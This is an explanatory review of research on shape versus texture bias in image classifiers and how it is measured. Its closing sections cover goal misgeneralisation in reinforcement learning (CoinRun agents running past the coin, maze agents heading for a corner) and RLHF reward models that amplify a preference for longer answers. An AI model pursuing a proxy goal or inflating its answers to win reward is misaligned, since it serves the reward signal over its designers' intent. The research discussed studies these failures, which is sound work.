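If networks prefer texture because it predicts the labels, they should stop preferring it once it no longer does. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its fur turns into brushstrokes that carry little information about its class. The researchers used AdaIN to repaint the photographs, partly because it was fast and partly so that the training and test images would come from different style-transfer methods.

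ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The architecture was unchanged, so the architecture does not force the network to prefer texture.

| Training data for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
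| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The strong preference for shape and the improved accuracy come from different networks. The network in the second row has the 81% shape bias, but it lost about 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network in the last row gained 0.59 points, which may be partly due to longer training, because the networks trained on stylised images started from one already trained on ImageNet, and the last of them then went through two further rounds of training. The improvement in object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object, is larger and so harder to dismiss.

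### Classifying from small patches

A preference for texture does little harm to performance on ImageNet because the task mostly does not require a grasp of whole objects. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50 so that it could only use small square patches. Their network, BagNet, scores each patch for every class, averages the scores over the image and picks the class with the highest average. It ignores where the patches are, so five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

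The images are 224 pixels wide. With patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image, BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. This measure is called top-5 accuracy, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9%. With patches 17 pixels wide, each about 0.6% of the image, BagNet's top-5 accuracy was still 80.5%, as good as AlexNet's.

Some of the evidence BagNet used had little to do with the object. People usually photograph the tench, a large fish, while holding it up, so BagNet often recognised it by the fingers in front of a greenish background, the same kind of cue as the snow around a snowmobile. Other evidence was part of the object, such as a flamingo's beak. A beak fits into a small patch but has a shape of its own, so BagNet's accuracy shows that local information is nearly enough to classify ImageNet images, but not that texture in the narrow sense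 is.

Stylising the images removes much of this local information. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested a BagNet with 9-pixel patches on Stylized-ImageNet, its top-5 accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ImageNet. The drop was much smaller for the ordinary ResNet-50, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between BagNets and ordinary networks, since BagNet's success doesn't prove that they work the same way. They scrambled photographs with a method that preserves the Gram matrices but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. They also hid several parts of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the combined effect if the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts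 more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks. VGG-16 therefore seems to come close to counting patches, which is consistent with its shape bias being the lowest of the four networks.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using the shape as the correct label in some runs and the texture in others. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. Because both come from the same alphabet, neither task has an unfair advantage. Both networks learned to name the large letter at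 least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter with fewer examples and less training.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the preference for texture comes from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive bias of convolutional networks. The role of ImageNet is well supported, but the letter experiments alone don't rule out inductive bias. In each run, only shape or only texture predicted the label, while in ImageNet both usually do. The networks of Shah and colleagues could also learn complex cues when they had to, but ignored them whenever a simple one was available.

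Their other experiments changed how the networks trained on ImageNet. In standard training, the network sees a random crop of each photograph, and the crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph's area. A small crop of a cat may show plenty of fur but no outline. Training on the centre of each photograph instead increased the shape bias of all four networks they tried. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

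The researchers then went back to random crops and added changes that make surface detail less reliable. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
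| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last network chose shape over texture more often than not, although its training included no stylised images. More than a third of its answers on the cue-conflict images still matched neither cue. Most of the improvement on sketches came from distorting the colours. The last three steps raised shape bias by 26 points and accuracy on sketches by less than one point, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost five points. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) likewise reports that changing the visual input during training made a network rely more on shape.

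Architecture and objective had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image, gave 37.0%. But a network trained with labels on images altered in the same way scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

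A network that classifies images by texture may still contain information about shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to identify an image's shape or texture from their internal activations. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. From ResNet-50's, it identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Its accuracy for shape fell in later layers, which suggests that the networks discard much of the shape information just before the output.

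Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found further evidence that a network can learn to detect shapes but give them little weight. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted it to stylised ones by changing only the numbers that scale and shift each channel, leaving its filters as they were. The network then named the shape in 130 of 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63.

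The preference for texture therefore has at least two causes. Texture and other local cues predict most ImageNet labels, and random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue than it is in the full photographs. Hermann and colleagues attribute both causes to the data, but people chose to crop the images, presumably to improve accuracy, and strengthened the preference for texture as a side effect.

### Scores of later models

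Vision transformers tend to have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks, but attention alone doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), a convolutional network with very large filters had a much higher shape bias than networks with small filters or Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The paper attributes the difference to how much of the image a network takes in at once. This would explain why ordinary vision transformers, which attend to the whole image, score higher, and why attention over small neighbourhoods made so little difference in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues.

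Increasing a model's size may also help. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their model matched human preferences between shape and texture better than any earlier model. But more data alone is not enough. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images. It was generally more accurate than the standard version, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

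A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Many use an encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for one CLIP encoder on its own. The researchers also showed the cue-conflict images to a range of vision-language models and asked each to pick one of the 16 classes. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 but below people. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well score differently.

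The wording of the prompt also affected shape bias, which in one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% with prompts that favoured texture to 72% with prompts that favoured shape. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed, so the model was not just making more mistakes. The full range may not hold for other images, because the researchers had another language model search for effective prompts using the test images. Pushing models towards texture was generally easier than pushing them further towards shape.

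Like the models, people could only partly set aside their usual preference when instructed to. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

Gavrikov and colleagues also examined which part of a vision-language model determines whether it answers by shape or by texture. The encoder passes on information about both cues, since the same encoder can lead to different answers with different language models and prompts. A shape-bias score for such a model therefore describes the model together with a prompt. In the models whose confidence they could measure, the language model put almost all its confidence in a single answer, and the second-ranked answer usually didn't match the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

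### Did the designers intend shape?

ImageNet's labels specify what a photograph shows, but not how to recognise it. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture belong to the same object, so the designers did not need to choose between them. Their intentions therefore do not settle how a model should classify a cat with elephant skin, as with the photograph of a cow and a camel side by side. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that either answer would be correct if we consider only the information in the image. ResNet-50 has a strong bias towards texture relative to human choices, but this preference need not be a bias relative to ImageNet's labels, because texture helps the model get them right.

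Some users of these networks want them to rely on shape more than texture. Neuroscientists use convolutional networks as models of human vision, and a network that reaches the same answers as people from different cues is a poor model. Hermann and colleagues also worry that people who assume a system processes images as they do will misjudge when it will fail. But they add that human visual judgements have biases too, which designers should keep out of their models.

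The intention is clearer for sketches, since almost anyone would want a classifier to recognise a drawing of a cat, which has the right outline but no fur. A rule that depends on fur is therefore a shortcut. But many dog breeds have similar shapes, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that a model may need texture to tell them apart. A designer who thought about both cases would probably want the classifier to use both shape and texture.

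### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape has a practical advantage, because noise, rain and snow disturb an object's texture more than its outline. In one series of tests, their network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the standard one on every distortion except blur. On ImageNet-C, however, its corruption error was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. Training on both stylized and ordinary images lowered the error substantially, to 69.3.

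Stylised images make texture uninformative, but they also make the training data more varied, and either change could improve robustness. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two by training networks on edge maps, line drawings that an edge detector makes from photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding variety of style. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a smaller network, ResNet-18, and every network also trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images and the shape bias calculated from those answers.

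| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

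Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias by the number of shape answers, so they rank the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. The formula reverses that ranking, because the network trained on stylised photographs hardly ever named the texture. Their main conclusion holds on either measure. Training on edge maps greatly increased the preference for shape but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Of the five networks with additional training, the most robust had the weakest preference for shape. All four networks trained on some form of stylised image were more robust than the two that were not, so the variety of styles explains robustness better than the preference for shape does.

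Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether shape bias predicts performance more generally, using 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Shape bias did not consistently predict performance across their tests. It was most consistently related to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which fell as shape bias rose. Among the models without adversarial training, a higher shape bias was moderately correlated with better recognition of sketches, paintings and other renditions. The adversarially trained models did best on these images, and against adversarial attacks, when their shape bias was around 50%. These models were otherwise very similar, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

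The fall in ordinary accuracy does not necessarily contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy among 16 networks. Those networks had different architectures and the same training settings, while Gavrikov and Keuper kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. A better architecture may extract more information about shape without losing any about texture, but training a given network to disregard texture removes a cue that works on most photographs.

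## Whether the cue-conflict test measures what classifiers rely on

The cue-conflict test shows whether a classifier follows shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. In ordinary photographs they indicate the same class, so the test does not show how much the classifier needs either cue. Newer tests remove one cue or present it alone, and their results do not always match the 2019 cue-conflict results.

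### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

A model's preference between two cues is the cue it follows when they point to different answers. Its reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when researchers suppress that cue. Its sensitivity to a cue is how well it finds the right answer from that cue alone.

A model's preference between cues can differ greatly from its reliance on them. The cow and camel model with weights of 0.49 for the animal and 0.51 for the background follows the background in every conflict, so its preference for the background is complete. But if we blank out the background, a cow still gives a total of 0.49 and a camel −0.49, so every answer is right. Every answer is also right if we blank out the animal instead. The model is fully sensitive to both cues but relies on neither, because either one is enough on its own.

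Shape bias is a ratio, so it measures which cue a model prefers but not how sensitive the model is to each. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture right 2% of the time. That model has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean a model has become better at recognizing shapes or worse at recognizing textures.

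### Objections to the images and the icons

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the 2019 experiment. One is that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with texture, so a boat with the "texture" of a chair contains some of the chair's shape.

Kim and colleagues found statistical signs of this leakage. If the textures contained no shape, networks' accuracy on a class's texture should be unrelated to their accuracy on its silhouette or outline, but there was some positive correlation. Accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated with accuracy on outlines but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the images test an object's overall form rather poorly.

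Another objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks pool evidence from the whole image, so a larger area of texture adds more evidence for the texture's class. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that shape bias rose substantially across 86 models when the texture outside the object was masked. For ordinary models, the increase was about as large as the one that training on stylised images produces on the original test. Since the models were unchanged, this is good evidence that part of the measured preference for texture comes from the way the images were made.

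The remaining objection is that the icons people clicked on show each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues used written class names instead, but their experiment contained no conflicting cues, so it doesn't show how much the icons mattered.

People also find many of the textures hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the 2019 images, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. In one image, by contrast, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable. The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between people beyond what chance would produce:

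kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. If people used all 16 classes equally often, 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer about 34% of the time. People may therefore have chosen shape so often in 2019 partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures. This can't explain why the networks so often chose the texture, though.

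### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly. They took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes, and altered them in four ways:

- To remove global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the nine tiles.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
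- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, so a low figure means strong reliance on the altered feature.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
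|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks mostly rely on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this reliance look like a texture bias. Removing local shape also reduced people's accuracy the most, but by far less than it reduced ResNet-50's.

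A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's 28% to 62%, so its architecture does not explain its weakness. Part of that gain may come from practice with broken-up images, since the recipe blanks out parts of some training photographs and pastes parts of others together. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, did no better than the standard ResNet-50 on shuffled tiles, despite a more elaborate training recipe.

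Reliance also depends on the task. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of natural, medical and satellite images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (altered − chance) ÷ (original − chance)

With ten classes, for example, chance is 10%, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.5.

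On natural images, the networks lost the most accuracy when tiles were shuffled. Medical models relied more on colour, except for a chest X-ray model whose images were already grey. Satellite models relied most on texture, presumably because fields and residential areas are largely defined by their surface patterns. Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite models less dependent on texture and colour. Even within ImageNet, reliance varied by class, and local shape mattered unusually little for corn, guacamole and stone walls.

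### Problems with the suppression test

Most of the 800 photographs were those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. They probably contain unusually clear examples of the cues it uses, so the results may not carry over to typical photographs. Burgert and colleagues also ran the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network kept an average of 24% of its accuracy after shuffling and 62% after smoothing. Local shape still mattered more, but the loss from smoothing was 38%, nearly twice the 20% in the main experiment. The larger number of classes may account for some of the increase, since texture helps to separate similar classes.

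The main experiment also counted a model's answer as correct only if the model gave it a probability above 50%. Taking the most probable class instead raised ResNet-50's result without local shape from 28% to 36%, but did not change the ranking of the cues.

Shuffling creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips along the tile borders of a shuffled image and laid them over the original photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the strips alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The researchers are right that false edges do not explain the whole loss, but the strips alone produced about half of it. The strips had much less effect on ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, for which the figures were 91% and 35%. Some of the damage from the strips is genuine loss of shape, because they also interrupt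 real contours.

More basically, nobody knows how much smoothing is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling. On the researchers' measures, a typical filter setting left about 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left 18% of the shape. These percentages measure different properties, so we can't conclude that the shuffling was three times as strong, but it may well have been stronger. The texture measures also can't exceed 100%, so they would not reveal any fine detail that the false edges added.

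Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, and calculated how well these separated the 16 classes:

separability = spread between class averages ÷ spread within classes

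Their damage score is the fraction of separability that the images lose when they are altered. If separability falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They blurred the photographs to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy on blurred images than on warped ones, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

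This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but the new scale may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both transformations, and at one typical setting, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse on blurred images than on warped ones. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the accuracy lost to blurring may be due to lost shape information.

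The damage score is open to question. The researchers found the directions that best separate the classes from the same 800 clean photographs, with up to 512 numbers for each photograph. With so many numbers for so few images, some of the separation is probably accidental, and any change to the images would reduce that accidental separation whether or not the change removed useful information. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the transformations, models, images and measurements they chose. Their result shows that the ranking of shape and texture is sensitive to the method, which is a good reason to doubt any simple ranking.

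### Showing one cue by itself

Kim and colleagues avoided mixing cues by building REFINED-BIAS, a set of images that each contain only one cue. They chose ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They drew the shapes as white outlines on a black background and made the textures by rearranging patches from inside the object. Kappa rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, partly because the images were clearer and partly because the researchers had chosen easier classes, ones recognisable by a single cue.

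Their measure of sensitivity uses the position of the correct class in the model's full ranking of possible answers:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct class)

If the correct class comes first, second and fourth on three images, sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3 = 0.58. Unlike accuracy, sensitivity gives a model partial credit when the correct class ranks below first. It is also calculated from a ranking of every class the model can predict, whereas the 2019 test uses only 16. That restriction made little difference for ResNet-50, whose shape bias on the old images was 22% with the restriction and a little under 20% without it.

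Kim and colleagues define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. They report 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the 2019 images, though the sensitivities in their table give 0.50. The lower figure does not refute the higher one, because the new test never puts the cues in conflict. The cow and camel model, which can use either cue alone, would score 0.5 on the new test and still follow the background whenever the cues conflict.

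The separate sensitivities are more informative than their ratio. The table compares four of the 32 versions of ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues tested.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the 2019 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Modern recipe that blends photographs | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
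| Adversarial, with large alterations | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias, yet it is worse than the standard one at recognising both shapes and textures. The modern recipe greatly improved shape recognition but hardly changed shape bias. When the researchers stored the parameters of several ResNets with less and less numerical precision, shape bias on the old images rose while sensitivity to both cues fell.

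Across the 32 versions, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to rise with sensitivity to both shape and texture. This may help explain why Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy fell as shape bias rose. A network can become more accurate by using both cues better, and shape bias, which is a ratio, need not reflect that improvement. This is only a correlation, and it does not hold for every comparison. When Kim and colleagues compared convolutional architectures with similar training, those that take in more of the image at once were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, while the much more accurate ResNet-152 scored 0.64 and 0.52.

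Kim and colleagues also argue that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture, and Burgert and colleagues concede that smoothing can leave visible traces of it. Kim and colleagues' objection that the test still depends on ratios is less convincing, because the test divides a model's accuracy by its own earlier accuracy and reports each cue separately, so it doesn't hide whether a model uses one cue or both.

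Their third argument is that the suppression test failed to show a shift towards shape in networks trained to use shape, whereas REFINED-BIAS did. This argument assumes we already know what each kind of training does. For example, Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to affect neither cue, and they counted the lack of a significant change in preference as support for their test. If a new test is judged by whether it matches such expectations, its results can't also be independent evidence for them.

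The choice of classes is another weakness. None of the shape-focused training methods produced a significant shift on the new test when the classes lacked a distinctive shape or texture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more classes are needed, that outlines may not capture an object's three-dimensional form, and that nobody has yet separated texture completely from shape. Networks also rarely see white outlines in training, so a low score could partly reflect unfamiliarity, as with the line drawings in the 2019 study.

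### The same pieces in two arrangements

Visual anagrams test whether a model can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate 72 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model passes only if it identifies both, so it can't pass by looking at the pieces and ignoring their arrangement. With nine possible classes, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

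ResNet-50 passed on 17% of the pairs. The test is strict, since a model that recognised 41% of the pictures, each independently of the others, would pass on only about 17% of pairs. BagNets, which see only small patches, passed on between 1% and 6%, so a model probably can't pass just by looking at the joins between pieces. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained with ordinary labels passed on 24% of pairs, while SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, passed on 78%.

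Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raised shape bias but had little effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also better predicted whether a model classifies by the object or by its background, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

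This may be reconcilable with the finding by Kim and colleagues that training on stylised images made ResNet-50 more sensitive to shape. An outline drawing contains local contours, such as those of an ear or a wheel, as well as the overall form. Training on stylised images may improve the network's use of local contours without teaching it how the parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way often still based its decisions on small, texture-rich fragments.

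The anagrams have their own limits. There are only 72 pairs, they include only pictures the diffusion model can produce, and they all test whole objects. A model could also fail because it has rarely seen paintings of this kind.

### What remains of the 2019 claim

Geirhos and colleagues correctly reported that, on their images, ResNet-50 and similar networks follow the texture much more often than people do. The size of the gap is less certain, because people often can't identify the texture, and it also covers the background.

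The broader idea that these networks depend on local information has also held up fairly well. A standard ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when an image's nine large tiles are shuffled, and it does poorly on anagrams. It is still unsettled whether that local information is mainly texture. Burgert and colleagues say it is mainly shape, and Jiang and colleagues say the networks rely more on texture, but neither study's pair of transformations cleanly separates shape from texture. Some of the dispute is about definitions, since a small curve in an animal's fur could count as either.

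The evidence doesn't support a fixed texture bias in convolutional networks. Training on stylised images changed the preference in 2019, and modern training also changes reliance and sensitivity. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, 2026) still attributes the poor performance of standard convolutional networks to "a strong inductive texture bias" and reports reducing ResNet-50's texture bias from 55.11% to 29.73%. The starting figure is far below the 78% that Geirhos and colleagues found for a ResNet-50, so the two scores are not interchangeable. The fall could come from better recognition of shapes, worse recognition of textures or both.

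A bias score is informative only alongside the shape and texture results behind the ratio and the share of answers that match neither cue. Researchers should also report how well people recognise each cue in the same images, because a preference for the only legible cue means little. For a suppression test, they should report how much of each cue remains and what damage the alteration does by itself. They should name the training recipe as well as the network, because the same architecture can score 22% or 74% for shape.

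## Preferences learned from reward and human ratings

Image classifiers learn from labels, but other models learn from a score, called a reward, that measures how well they did without specifying what they should have done. In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. As with labels, several different rules can fit the same rewards, including rules the designers did not intend.

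### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates as many different levels as the researchers want, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

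Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right. During training this rule earned as much reward as going to the coin, so the reward could not distinguish the two rules, just as the labels could not distinguish cows from grass. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

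An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its success rate is therefore hardly any evidence that it was looking for the coin.

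When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks up about 55% of the moved coins, it loses less than 1% of the available reward (45% of 2%), so even a slight difference in reward can be enough to change what an agent learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing the coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level also fixed it.

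The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at different spots in a region around the corner, the agents kept going to the corner until the region was quite large. This earned less reward than going to the cheese would have, so the learning method must be part of the explanation.

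In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The reward did not favour colour over shape, but when the researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

### From comparisons to a score

A program can easily check whether an agent has a coin, but not whether an answer gives good advice. Chatbot developers therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model trained to predict text and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers.

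People then read a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score R. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

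In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty:

objective = average score − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. The number λ sets how much that change counts.

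### How optimisation enlarges a slight lean

Suppose every question has one short and one long answer of equal quality, and raters choose the long one 55% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when the model predicts that same 55%, which requires the long answer to score higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20.

Suppose also that the starting model writes the long answer half the time. If the optimised model writes it with probability p, the objective, leaving out a constant, is

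0.20p − λ × (p ln 2p + (1 − p) ln 2(1 − p))

Setting the slope to zero gives ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.20 ÷ λ. The best p therefore depends heavily on the penalty.

| λ | Long answers after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.12 | 84% |
| 0.04 | 99% |

The reward model in this example reproduces the raters' choices exactly. Their preference grows stronger only in the last step, because optimisation raises the score rather than matching the proportions in which people chose the answers. The classifier that labelled every unclear photograph of a cook "woman" exaggerated a real difference for the same reason.

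The same effect can occur without reinforcement learning. Developers can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. If each answer independently has an even chance of being long, a set of eight will include at least one long answer 255 times out of 256, and a long one will score highest under a reward model that favors length.

In real training, the length bias may grow less than in the table, because answers also differ in quality and training may stop well short of the optimum. It may also grow more if the reward model relies on length more heavily than the raters did.

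### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by readers' upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic comparisons, made by prompting a language model for better and worse replies. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

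| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

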